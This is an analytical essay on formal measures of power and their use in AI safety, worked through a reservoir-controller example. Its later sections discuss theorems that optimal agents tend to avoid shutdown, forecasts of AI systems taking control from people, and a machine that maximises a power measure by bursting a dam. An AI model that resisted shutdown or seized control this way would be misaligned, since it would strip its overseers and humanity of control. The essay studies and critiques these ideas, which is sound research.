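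Permuted inclusion predicts choices only weakly. Suppose one controller has a single setting, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for 0, 1 and 10 metres. Another has two settings, the first with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the same distances, and the second with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping 0 and 1 metres turns the first controller's probabilities into those of the second controller's first setting, so the second controller gives more power. But agents that prefer 0 metres to 1 choose the first controller, and agents that prefer 1 metre to 0 choose the second. The extra setting benefits only agents that would have chosen the second controller anyway, so each controller is chosen half the time.

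Under permuted interiority, strictly more agents choose A than B. A renamed copy of B lies inside A's region, with room on every side. Agents who prefer the copy to B therefore choose A, and by symmetry they are as numerous as the agents who prefer B to the copy. Some of the agents who prefer B to the copy also choose A. This is because an agent who finds B and the copy equally good does better in A than in either, and agents with slightly different goals, who slightly prefer B to the copy, still do better in A.

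The prediction is not absolute. Suppose a stuck controller produces 10 metres with probability 0.8 and each other level with probability 0.1. Another has three settings, with these probabilities for 0, 1 and 10 metres:

- 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05
- 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05
- 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25

If we swap 0 and 10 metres, the stuck controller's lottery falls inside the triangle formed by the adjustable controller's settings. The adjustable controller therefore gives more power, but an agent that wants only 10 metres chooses the stuck one.

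Both proofs assume that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a position or its renamed copy. This is true when the renaming consists of swaps, so that doing it twice restores the original names. Turner and colleagues build this restriction into their definition of a copy. Tarsney allows any renaming, and the assumption is false for some of them. For example, suppose a lottery gives the three levels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a second lottery moves each probability one place along, giving 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Each lottery is a renamed copy of the other, so permuted inclusion ranks them equally. But an agent that wants only 0 metres prefers the first, while agents that want only 1 metre or only 10 metres prefer the second. If nearly all agents want just one level, and each level is equally likely to be the one they want, about two thirds of agents prefer the second lottery. Both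 results hold if renaming is limited to swaps.

| Relation | A has more power than B if | Probability that a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and others | More than 1/2 |
| Interiority | B lies inside A without touching its edge | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion, with swaps | A offers all of B's lotteries and others, after swapping names | At least 1/2 |
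| Permuted interiority, with swaps | B lies inside A without touching its edge, after swapping names | More than 1/2 |

### The two controllers and absolute power

None of the four relations ranks the wide controller against the exact one, because only the exact controller can guarantee a level and only the wide one can produce 10 metres. Renaming doesn't make them comparable either, because it leaves the wide controller's small triangle where it is and moves the exact controller's line to another side of the large triangle, which the small triangle doesn't touch.

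In the determinised model, the wide controller can produce any level with certainty, so mixtures of its settings fill the whole triangle. Tarsney calls this ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1 "absolute power". No position ranks higher under inclusion, and every agent likes absolute power at least as much as anything else it could have. The wide controller becomes the most powerful position possible because the determinised model ignores its misses. When we included them, we couldn't rank it against its rival.

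Determinising the model also changes the predicted choice. With the misses included, random agents choose the exact controller at least two thirds of the time, although no relation ranks it higher. The reason is the same as for its winning four of the six arrangements of rewards. In the determinised model, agents that want 10 metres most choose the wide controller and the rest are indifferent, so overall they choose the wide controller two thirds of the time if there are no ties between levels.

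Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power is an idealisation, but argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries only slightly changes both what a position is worth to an agent and the probability that a random agent chooses it. The reservoir example supports the first claim but not the second. If the wide controller hits its level 99 times in 100, at least two thirds of random agents still choose the exact controller, although they gain at most 0.01 by doing so on a utility scale from 0 to 1. A small fee for the exact controller would therefore change most agents' choices.

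Nearly absolute power has a more secure advantage over positions that offer no certain outcomes. A wide controller that hits 99 times in 100 contains the original controller in its interior, so every random agent chooses the wide one. Tarsney concludes that his results are more informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-total control than about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from such control and seeking power is risky.

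### Why every such ranking has gaps

Tarsney also proves that no way of ranking all positions can predict the choices of every kind of random agent, even weakly. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With three, it uses the wide controller and a blocking controller, whose operator can rule out any one level, after which the water settles at one of the other two with equal probability.

An easily pleased agent assigns utility 1 to two levels and 0 to the third. With the blocking controller, it rules out the bad level and gets an expected utility of 1. With the wide controller, it aims at a good level and gets 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A hard-to-please agent finds only one level acceptable. It gets that level half the time with the blocking controller and 3/5 of the time with the wide controller.

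| Agent | Blocking controller | Wide controller |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased (utilities 1, 1 and 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please (utilities 1, 0 and 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The results don't depend on which particular levels the agent likes. A random agent almost always chooses the blocking controller if almost all agents are easily pleased, and the wide one if almost all are hard to please. Both populations can satisfy Tarsney's three conditions, as long as every other kind of utility function keeps a small probability. Ranking either controller first is therefore wrong for one of the populations, and ranking them equally is wrong for both.

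We can predict the choice once we know how utilities are distributed. Call the utilities a, b and c, from best to worst. The blocking controller is worth (a + b)/2, and the wide one is worth 0.6a + 0.2b + 0.2c. The blocking controller is better when the gain from the second-best level to the best, a − b, is less than twice the loss from the second-best level to the worst, b − c. If the utilities are independent and uniform, this is true for two thirds of agents.

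### Tarsney's numerical candidate

Tarsney considers one natural way to give every position a number. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "0 or 1 metres". For each event, we find the greatest probability the agent can give it from that position, then average these probabilities over all events. With three levels, there are eight events, including the impossible event, which contains no levels, and the certain event, which contains all three.

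| Event | Wide controller | Exact controller | Blocking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 metres | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 metre | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 metres | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 1 metres | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 10 metres | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 10 metres | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Any level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

A jammed controller scores 0.5 whatever lottery it is stuck on, because the probabilities of each event and its opposite add up to 1. An all-powerful operator scores 0.875 rather than 1, because even it can't bring about the impossible event.

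The measure ranks the wide and exact controllers as most random agents would, but it also ranks the blocking controller above the wide one, which is wrong for hard-to-please agents. This happens because the average assumes something about agents' goals. If we treat each event as a list of the levels an agent finds acceptable, averaging over all events assumes that each level is acceptable with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The measure is therefore POWER for one particular distribution of rewards. Any other formula that gives every position a number will also fail for some population of random agents, because it must either rank one of the blocking and wide controllers above the other or rank them equally.

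Welfare economists faced the same choice when they tried to measure how much opportunity a set of options gives a person. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reviews their work and objects to the "severe incompleteness" of set inclusion and the "profound arbitrariness" of counting options. He describes a compromise for cases where we know which preferences a person might have, but not which they will have. One set then offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every possible preference. This ranking is the same as set inclusion if any preference is possible, and it ranks every pair of sets by their best options if only one is. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to rank the remaining pairs by giving each possible utility function a probability and averaging the value of each set's best option, as POWER does.

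Foster's compromise can rank the two reservoir controllers without such probabilities. Suppose everyone in the town thinks that 10 metres is best and an empty reservoir is worst, and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. They disagree about the utility, x, of 1 metre. The exact controller is worth x, and the wide controller, aimed at 10 metres, is worth 0.6 + 0.2x. The wide controller is better whenever x is below 0.75, so if everyone puts x below that, it gives more power by this standard, even if nobody knows how common each view is. If some people put x at 0.5 and others at 0.9, the controllers remain unranked.

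### Are these results trivial?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that some definitions make it a tautology that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, more of it can never hurt. Gallow calls this result "uninteresting" because the same is true of cost-free birthday candles, which is no reason to expect advanced AI systems to collect them.

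Tarsney replies that, unlike his own relations, the definition Gallow criticises depends on an agent's particular ends. He grants that his first two results are elementary, but denies that this makes them empty. They imply that agents may give something up or run a risk for a more powerful position, and they cover survival and information as special cases. He also concedes that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most actions close off something that others leave open. He compares his results to the theorem that free information never harms an agent that maximises expected utility, which is informative even though real information is almost never free.

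This reply answers the charge of tautology better than it answers Gallow's other point, that something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion pounds useful, but isn't likely to spend a lifetime trying to earn it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar point about robbing a bank, which most people wouldn't do even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Tarsney's framework can include such drawbacks as extra branches or worse outcomes in the decision tree. But once it does, the more powerful position usually no longer includes the other, and we can't tell whether the gain outweighs the drawbacks without knowing the agent's goals.

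Gallow also questions what counts as an outcome. Tarsney's inclusion relation requires that two actions can lead to exactly the same outcome, such as 1 metre of water. Gallow argues that real agents may care about how an outcome comes about, so a realistic description should record which action the agent took. "1 metre with the wide controller" and "1 metre with the exact controller" are then different outcomes, and neither controller's options can include the other's. Nobody who has chosen a controller has absolute power under this description, because the choice has ruled out every outcome that involves the other controller.

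The permuted relations still hold after this change. In the determinised model, the wide controller leads to three outcomes and the exact controller to two. Swapping names turns the exact controller's options into a subset of the wide controller's options, so random agents are still at least as likely to choose the wide controller. If the utilities of all five outcomes are independent and uniform, the wide controller leads to the best outcome with probability 3/5.

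Gallow finds a similar tendency towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and each day can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If its desires for the prizes are independent and random, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because the first prize is the best of the five only one time in five. But the action that allows more choices is not always the safer one. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that picks its whole plan at the start, with random desires about each way the game could go, will probably play.

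## Measuring power when other agents also act

So far, every model of the two controllers has used fixed probabilities for the rest of the world. Now suppose a neighbour can interfere with the exact controller. The operator's setting takes effect with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 the neighbour overrides it and picks any of the three levels. The wide controller works as before, and only the weather causes its misses.

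An operator who wants 1 metre of water sets the exact controller to 1 metre. A hostile neighbour picks another level at every opportunity, so the operator succeeds with probability 0.7. A neighbour who picks at random chooses 1 metre a third of the time, so the probability rises to 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. A helpful neighbour also chooses 1 metre, so the operator is certain to succeed.

| Neighbour | Chance of success if the operator wants 0 metres, or wants 1 metre | Chance of success if the operator wants 10 metres |
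|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.7 | 0 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Helpful | 1 | 0.3 |

The equipment is the same in every row. Each setting leads to a lottery that gives seven tenths of the weight to the operator's choice and three tenths to the neighbour's. Until the model specifies what the neighbour does, these lotteries are incomplete, and the operator has no reachable set to measure. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to specify the neighbour's behaviour.

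### Holding the other players' strategies fixed

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos defines a player's POWER relative to the strategies that the other players follow, because how well a player can do depends on those strategies. On a team project, for example, your teammates might carry out all your wishes, sabotage everything you do, or pursue their own aims.

The setting is a Bayesian game. Each player first receives a private goal, drawn from a joint distribution that everybody knows. All players then act at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on everyone's actions and on that player's own goal. A strategy specifies what a player does for each goal. If σ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, then

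POWERᵢ(σ) = the average over i's goals of [max over i's actions of i's expected reward, given σ].

Suppose again that the rewards for the reservoir's three levels are independent and uniform. The operator sets the exact controller to the better of 0 and 1 metres, which gives an average reward of 2/3. If the neighbour's choices give the operator an average reward of m, the operator's POWER is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3m. A hostile neighbour who knows the operator's goal picks the worst of the three levels, so m = 1/4. If the neighbour chooses at random, m = 1/2, and if a helpful neighbour picks the best level, m = 3/4.

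| Neighbour | POWER with the exact controller | POWER with the wide controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.542 | 0.6 |
| Random | 0.617 | 0.6 |
| Helpful | 0.692 | 0.6 |

A hostile neighbour reverses the ranking. A selfish neighbour who always picks 10 metres leaves the operator with a power of 0.617, the same as a neighbour who picks at random, because the operator is as likely to like 10 metres as any other level.

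Turner first considered assuming that the other players do all they can to thwart the player's goal, whatever it is, but decided that this "wasn't quite right". In an MDP, POWER measures how well an agent can do from its current state. Turner came to see the other players' strategies as the equivalent of that state, a part of the player's situation that the measure takes as given.

Stavrianos then proves a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. This follows because a player's POWER is the reward from the best reply, which is at least the reward the player actually gets. The actual rewards add up to c, so the total POWER is at least c, and it equals c only if every player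 is already making a best reply.

Suppose the operator and the neighbour each secretly write down "high" or "low". The operator wins a prize worth 1 if the words match, and the neighbour wins it if they differ. If both always write "high", each has a POWER of 1, because the operator wins every time and the neighbour could do so by switching to "low". The total is 2, although there is only one prize. If the operator starts choosing by coin toss, the neighbour's POWER falls to 1/2 and the operator's stays at 1. If the neighbour also tosses a coin, the operator's POWER falls to 1/2 and the total reaches its minimum of 1.

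Better play therefore takes POWER away from opponents without adding to the player's own. Stavrianos suggests a general principle of "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. A commenter found the theorem rather obvious, since better play by one side in such a game leaves less for the other. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did, and was surprised to be wrong.

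In games at the other extreme, all players get the same reward. Stavrianos suspects that POWER is not scarce in these games and that each player has as much of it as in the best case. *Game Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up, treats the two kinds of game as limiting cases of a general link between how well players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is. For the suspicion to be correct, at least one more condition is needed. Suppose two operators both want water, but it flows only if both open their valves. If both keep them shut, neither can get any water by acting alone, so each has a POWER of 0 despite their identical goals.

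This measure is accurate if the analyst knows what the others will do and the agent can't change it. The commenter pointed out that working out what the others will do is a hard problem in itself. The measure also leaves out the power to change what others do. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If the definition takes the other driver's swerving as given, the score doesn't show who caused it. Dahl's policeman raises the same problem unless the model includes how drivers respond to his orders. Stavrianos planned an extension to games with several steps, which could represent such responses.

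### Goals a person can attain in practice

Heitzig and Potham don't assume that people make best replies, or even that they have correct beliefs about one another. Their measure is meant for an AI system, which they call a robot, that has a model of the people around it but doesn't know their goals. A goal is a set of states the person might want to reach. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each goal g and action a, find the chance of success Q(g, a) that the person expects. This uses the person's beliefs about other people, and assumes that the robot will take the worst action it has not promised to avoid.
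2. Predict the person's behaviour. With some probability they follow habit. Otherwise they choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power βQ(g, a), so a higher β means fewer mistakes.
3. Find the chance V(g) that the person really attains the goal, given this behaviour, the robot's actual plan, and what other people are likely to do for the various goals they might have.
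4. Combine the goals: X = the sum over g of V(g)^ζ, and W = log₂ X.

W is the person's power in bits. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits.

In step 3, Heitzig and Potham give every possible goal of the other people the same probability. A competent neighbour who is equally likely to want each water level therefore picks each one a third of the time, like the random neighbour. The next table assumes one goal for each water level, an operator who makes no mistakes, and ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham use in their simulations.

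| Position | X | W in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wide controller | 3 × 0.6² = 1.08 | 0.11 |
| Exact controller, no neighbour | 1² + 1² + 0² = 2 | 1 |
| Exact controller, hostile neighbour | 0.7² + 0.7² + 0² = 0.98 | −0.03 |
| Exact controller, random neighbour | 0.8² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.29 | 0.37 |
| Exact controller, helpful neighbour | 1² + 1² + 0.3² = 2.09 | 1.06 |

When the neighbour picks at random, which controller has the higher X depends on the exponent ζ. With ζ = 1, X is the sum of the chances of success, and the wide controller leads by 1.8 to 1.7. Any exponent above 1 penalises uncertainty because it reduces low chances by a larger fraction than high ones. For example, squaring reduces 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of a fifth, but reduces 0.6 to 0.36, a loss of two fifths. Here, the exact controller leads only if ζ is above about 1.3.

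The penalty also applies to people who have no control. If the water always settles at 1 metre whatever the operator does, X = 1 and W = 0. If it settles at a random level, X = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 and W is about −1.58 bits, although both operators are equally helpless. Heitzig and Potham note that, with ζ = 2 and k goals that never overlap, scores range symmetrically from −log₂ k to log₂ k. But this scale can place a person who has a choice below one who has none. An operator who faces a hostile neighbour but can choose between two levels, and gets the chosen one 70 per cent of the time, scores slightly less than an operator whose controller has jammed at 1 metre. With ζ = 1 the order would be right, because X would be 1.4 for the first operator and 1 for the second.

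The logarithm makes the values of W add up across unconnected systems. If an operator also runs a second, unconnected reservoir, the chance of getting both wanted levels is the product of the separate chances, so the values of X multiply and their logarithms add. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes this additivity an axiom, along with the rule that adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining leaves the score unchanged.

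Mistakes reduce the score more when the right choice makes less difference. With β set to 3, an operator of the exact controller who wants 1 metre and correctly expects a random neighbour picks the right setting about 89 per cent of the time, because its success rate is 0.8 and the wrong setting's is 0.1. With the wide controller, the success rates are 0.6 and 0.2, and the operator picks the right setting only 62 per cent of the time. These mistakes increase the exact controller's lead from 0.26 bits to 0.80.

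Heitzig and Potham use the worst-case assumption in step 1 so that a robot's promises increase a person's measured power. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person who wants one of them has two buttons. If the robot has committed to what each button does, a person who makes no mistakes can get either task for certain, so W = 1 bit. If the robot keeps its plan for the buttons secret, the person expects the worst from both and presses one at random. Each task then has a success rate of 1/2, so X = 2 × (1/2)² and W = −1 bit. A robot that ignores the buttons and always does task A leaves the person with 0 bits, which is still more than with the secret plan.

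Beliefs affect the score only through behaviour, so the measure doesn't reward truth itself. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that people score higher with false beliefs about each other if those beliefs would help them attain more. They also show that the equations can have several solutions when the world can return to an earlier state. For example, a person who expects to choose badly later sees little benefit in choosing well now and so chooses badly, while a more confident person in the same position does better. The analyst then has to decide which solution to use as the measure of the person's power.

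A neighbour who wants to help or obstruct somebody has to find out that person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to prove that a person who scores highly on goal attainment can't keep the goal hidden. The minimum information that events reveal about the goal rises with the person's score. For three equally likely goals, each attained with probability 0.6, as with the wide controller, events reveal at least 0.21 bits about the goal.

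### Acting on one's own values or on random ones

In 2024 Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring a person's power by how much better the world turns out when they act on their own values than when they act on somebody else's. Let v and v′ be two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Then

power = the average of v(result of acting on v) − the average of v(result of acting on v′).

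Both terms use v to judge the result, and in both, anything that responds directly to the person's values, rather than through their actions, responds to v′.

Harms illustrates this with a queen whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each other dish 5 per cent of the time. If the servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time and otherwise choose equally between the other two dishes, the meal is worth 44.5 to her on average. If her orders were based on random values instead, each dish would be equally likely and the meal would be worth 13.3 to her on average. Her power over her diet is the difference, about 31. If the servants never made mistakes, it would be about 57. But if they read her face and always brought her favourite whatever she ordered, her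 power would be zero, because her orders would make no difference. The measure distinguishes control from luck, as Barry wanted.

With independent uniform rewards at the reservoir, the second term is always 1/2, so power equals the operator's average reward minus 1/2. The wide controller scores 0.1, and the exact controller without a neighbour scores 0.167. The effect of a neighbour depends on what the neighbour responds to.

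| Neighbour | Power with the exact controller |
|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.117 |
| Sees the setting and picks the same level | 0.167 |
| Sees the setting and picks the opposite one of 0 and 1 metres | 0.067 |
| Knows the operator's values and picks the best level | 0.117 |
| Knows the operator's values and picks the worst level | 0.117 |

A friend and a saboteur who both know the operator's real wishes get the same score as a coin-tosser, because in the formula they respond to v′, but the result is scored by v. This score is right for the friend, whose help does not depend on the operator's actions, but poor for the saboteur, since the operator does get worse water.

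A more serious difficulty is that the measure subtracts one term from another, so it can increase because the second term falls, even if the first stays the same. Suppose a person chooses between two uses for a field, and values the preferred one at 1 and the other at 0. Acting on their own values gives them 1, and acting on random values gives them 1/2, so their power is 1/2. Now suppose that each choice also destroys something that people who prefer the other use care about, so that the person values the unwanted use at −1. The first term is still 1, but the second falls to 0, so the person's power doubles. They can't get anything better than before, but they lose more if somebody else's values prevail.

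Harms noticed this possibility in 2024 and later found that it was much worse than it first seemed. Suppose a machine completely controls the reservoir and knows the operator's real wishes and which of the three levels the operator requested. It can also burst the dam, which everybody values at −10. An obedient machine gives the operator 3/4 in the first term and 1/2 in the second, so the operator's power is 0.25. Another machine bursts the dam whenever the request matches the operator's real wishes, and obeys otherwise.

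In the second term, the request and the wishes both come from v′, so they always match and the result is −10. In the first term, the request comes from v, but the machine compares it with v′. The two match a third of the time, so the average is 2/3 × 3/4 − 1/3 × 10, or about −2.8. The difference is about 7.2, nearly thirty times the obedient machine's score. But real people ask for what they want, so in practice this machine would always burst the dam.

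Harms conceded that a machine maximising the measure would have an incentive to ruin the world in this way, and considered two repairs. One drops the second term, so that power is the expected value of acting on one's own values. This removes the incentive, but a person who was merely lucky would again score highly. The other compares the person with someone whose actions, actual values and values used for judging are all unrelated. This keeps the minus sign and makes the formula harder to interpret. Harms recommended abandoning the measure except as a warning.

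Drawing v and v′ from a fixed distribution of values was a sounder choice than drawing them from the person's likely values. Under the second approach, making the person's values less predictable would usually increase their measured power, and fixing those values completely would reduce it to zero.

### What a person can guarantee

Oberman avoids having to predict the other agent by assuming the worst about it. In his model of an AI adviser, ε is the probability that the person follows the adviser's message. The overridden controller has the same structure, with ε = 0.3 and the neighbour in the place of the adviser. For each utility function u, the person's guaranteed value is

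W(u, ε) = max over the person's policies of [min over the adviser's policies of the person's expected value].

At the reservoir, the operator's best policy is to set the controller to the better of 0 and 1 metres, and the worst neighbour picks the worst of all three levels. So

W(u, 0.3) = 0.7 × max(u(0), u(1)) + 0.3 × min(u(0), u(1), u(10)).

The person's power is the collection of these values, one for every utility function. The table lists some of them, for utility functions that assign 1 to the levels the operator wants and 0 to the rest.

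| What the operator wants | Exact, no neighbour | Exact, with neighbour | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 metre | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 metres | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Any level but 10 metres | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Any level but 1 metre | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Any level but 0 metres | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The first of the two layers in Oberman's account of power is an order that requires no assumption about what people are likely to want. One position gives at least as much power as another if its guaranteed value is at least as high for every utility function. When ε = 0, this is the inclusion order applied to occupancy measures. The exact controller gives more power without the neighbour than with one. The order does not rank the exact controller against the wide controller in either case, but the exact controller is ahead in five rows of the table without a neighbour and in only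 two with one.

The second layer turns the collection into a single number, which requires another input. POWER uses a distribution over goals. Oberman uses the person's own utility function at the start of the relationship, and measures loss by comparing what the person could have attained alone at that time with what they can attain now. The total loss has three parts:

loss = damage to the person's situation + loss of guaranteed value − credit for actual help.

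Suppose the operator wants 1 metre and the neighbour is helpful. The situation is undamaged, the guaranteed value has fallen from 1 to 0.7, and the neighbour's help is worth 0.3, so the loss is 0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The operator has lost no value so far, but Oberman points out that the neighbour's kindness does not restore the guarantee. He connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

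Unlike the first layer, the single number can be high because of luck rather than control. An operator who wants 1 metre and whose controller is jammed at 1 metre has a guaranteed value of 1, compared with 0.7 for an operator who has a choice but also a neighbour. The number suits Oberman's purpose of tracking one person's losses over time, but it is a poor way to compare two people's power.

For the adviser, Oberman uses a different definition, the largest shift in total variation from the person's default, which is what would happen if the person carried on without advice:

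adviser's power = max over the adviser's policies of TV(occupancy with the adviser, default occupancy).

If the operator's default is to set 1 metre, a neighbour who always chooses another level shifts the occupancy measure by 0.3, counting both the setting that takes effect and the resulting level. The shift is the same whether or not the neighbour is friendly, and whether the water ends up one metre from the default or nine. Oberman defends using two definitions because the person's power depends on what they can still secure, while the adviser's depends on how much it could change, including the damage it could do.

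A lemma connects the two definitions. If the adviser's influence ε rises, the person's guaranteed value stays the same or falls for every utility function. Suppose the adviser's chance of overriding the person rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The adviser can use 0.3 of it as before and the other 0.2 to pick whatever the person would have chosen. This gives the same results as before, so the worst the adviser can do is now at least as bad. The same imitation shows that the range of results the adviser can produce never shrinks as ε rises.

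The argument depends on an assumption Oberman calls Echo. For anything the person could do, the adviser must have some message, or random mixture of messages, that produces the same action with the same consequences. Suppose Echo fails because the neighbour's valve can only fill the reservoir to 10 metres. An operator who wants 10 metres then gets it exactly as often as the neighbour intervenes, so raising the neighbour's influence from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the guaranteed value from 0.3 to 0.5. Oberman considers Echo realistic for a language model, which can recommend almost anything, including carrying on as before. It is less realistic for a navigation program that can only recommend toll roads.

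The lemma also covers only people whose own choices don't depend on the advice. It leaves out, for example, a driver who hears "turn left", infers that there is traffic ahead and works out a third route. Oberman shows that a person who can do this never has a lower guaranteed value than one who can't, but whether that value always falls as influence rises is still an open question. He applies these definitions to common safeguards for AI advisers and finds that each limits only part of the loss or the incentives behind it.

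### Choosing an assumption about other agents

The next table compares the four measures. For Harms's measure, the neighbour responds to the setting, and for guaranteed value, the operator wants 1 metre.

| Measure | Exact, hostile neighbour | Exact, random neighbour | Exact, helpful neighbour | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER in games | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 2 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
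| Harms | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The first three measures all put the wide controller ahead when the neighbour is hostile and behind otherwise. In this example, the assumption about the neighbour matters more than the choice between these three formulas. An analyst who averages over the neighbour's possible goals would recommend the exact controller, which would be the wrong choice if the neighbour turned out to be hostile.

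Guaranteed value protects against that error, but if it treats too many people as hostile, it can fail to show that one agent has more power than another. Suppose five councillors choose between two water levels by majority vote. If the other four are hostile, a councillor cannot guarantee either level, and neither can a bystander with no vote, so the measure rates them equally. If the other four vote at random, they split evenly 6 times in 16. The councillor then gets the preferred level with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 6/16, or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the bystander.

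Oberman assumes the worst about only one party, as do Heitzig and Potham. Oberman minimises over the adviser's messages and uses the model's ordinary probabilities for everyone else. Heitzig and Potham minimise over the actions the robot hasn't committed to, and only to predict what a cautious person would do. It makes sense to assume the worst about an influential agent whose motives nobody can check, and to use probabilities for a crowd of people with ordinary, varied aims.

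All four measures also take the person's possible goals as given. If the neighbour persuades the operator to want 10 metres, none of the scores in the table has to fall, because each covers a fixed range of goals or the operator's original goal. Lukes counted shaping other people's wants as a separate form of power whose victims may have no complaint. Oberman classes Dahl's kind of power as the adviser's influence, and the power to keep options from being considered as a fall in guaranteed value. He leaves changes in what people want to future work.

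## Using a measure of power in AI safety

AI safety researchers use measures of power for three purposes: to predict whether AI systems will seek power, to restrain a system from gaining it, and to give a system the objective of protecting people's power. A restraint has to work whatever the system's goals are, whereas a prediction depends on those goals. An objective has to remain sensible when a capable machine maximizes it.

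### From theorem to forecast

The theorems about POWER don't forecast anything by themselves. They show that in suitable environments, at least as many arrangements of any set of rewards favour staying switched on as favour shutdown. To conclude that a real AI system will take control from people, a forecaster has to add four claims:

1. The system pursues goals well enough that the best choice for its goals predicts what it does.
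2. Training doesn't favour the goals under which it would accept shutdown.
3. Keeping its own options open leads it to take resources or control from people.
4. It takes enough to leave humanity permanently without power.

Turner and Tadepalli's work on retargetable agents lets the forecaster assume less about how well the system chooses. Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about agents taking resources from people, which is that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

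In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes three easily confused claims. "Goal Realization" holds that certain things, such as money, would help many agents achieve their goals. "Goal Pursuit" holds that many agents would pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" holds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI could end humanity's control of its future requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad finds that the theorems establish something weaker.

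They mostly concern shutdown, which comes later in the argument. If a system already aims to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it, but not why it would have that aim. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that POWER is an ability to achieve goals, and its definition doesn't require anyone else to lose power. An agent may seek it to be best able to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

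The same paper tests the counting argument by imagining Dreamland, a large set of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. On the textbook grid described earlier, a patient agent can settle in any of eleven states, and it avoids the "off" state under 10/11 of reward functions. If the designers replace "off" with a Dreamland of 100 states, then by the same count the agent settles in Dreamland under 100/110 of reward functions, which is also 10/11. If this conclusion is right, the danger has an easy technical fix. If it is wrong because the agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was already a poor way to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

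Thorstad's most general objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates more arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

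As with the unlabelled buttons, the problem is what the probabilities represent. A forecaster who knows nothing about a system's goals may reasonably treat all arrangements as equally likely, but that distribution describes the forecaster's ignorance, and training does not choose among arrangements at random. If training made settling in "off" fifty times as likely to be the agent's favourite outcome as each of the ten alternatives, a patient agent on the textbook grid would accept shutdown with probability five-sixths. Training could also make agents less likely to accept shutdown, since engineers mostly reward systems for finishing tasks.

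### What defenders of the theorems can reply

Defenders of the counting argument can answer the Dreamland objection by assuming that an agent's goals depend only on certain features of states. If those features describe the outside world, all the sheep-counting states share the same features and count as one outcome, while staying awake still leads to many. This preserves the counting argument, but it requires evidence about which features the system's goals depend on.

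Thorstad also objects that the models treat AI systems as wise fools, clever enough to overpower humanity yet simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The results on retargetable agents help answer this objection because they require only that changing an agent's settings can redirect it, however it thinks.

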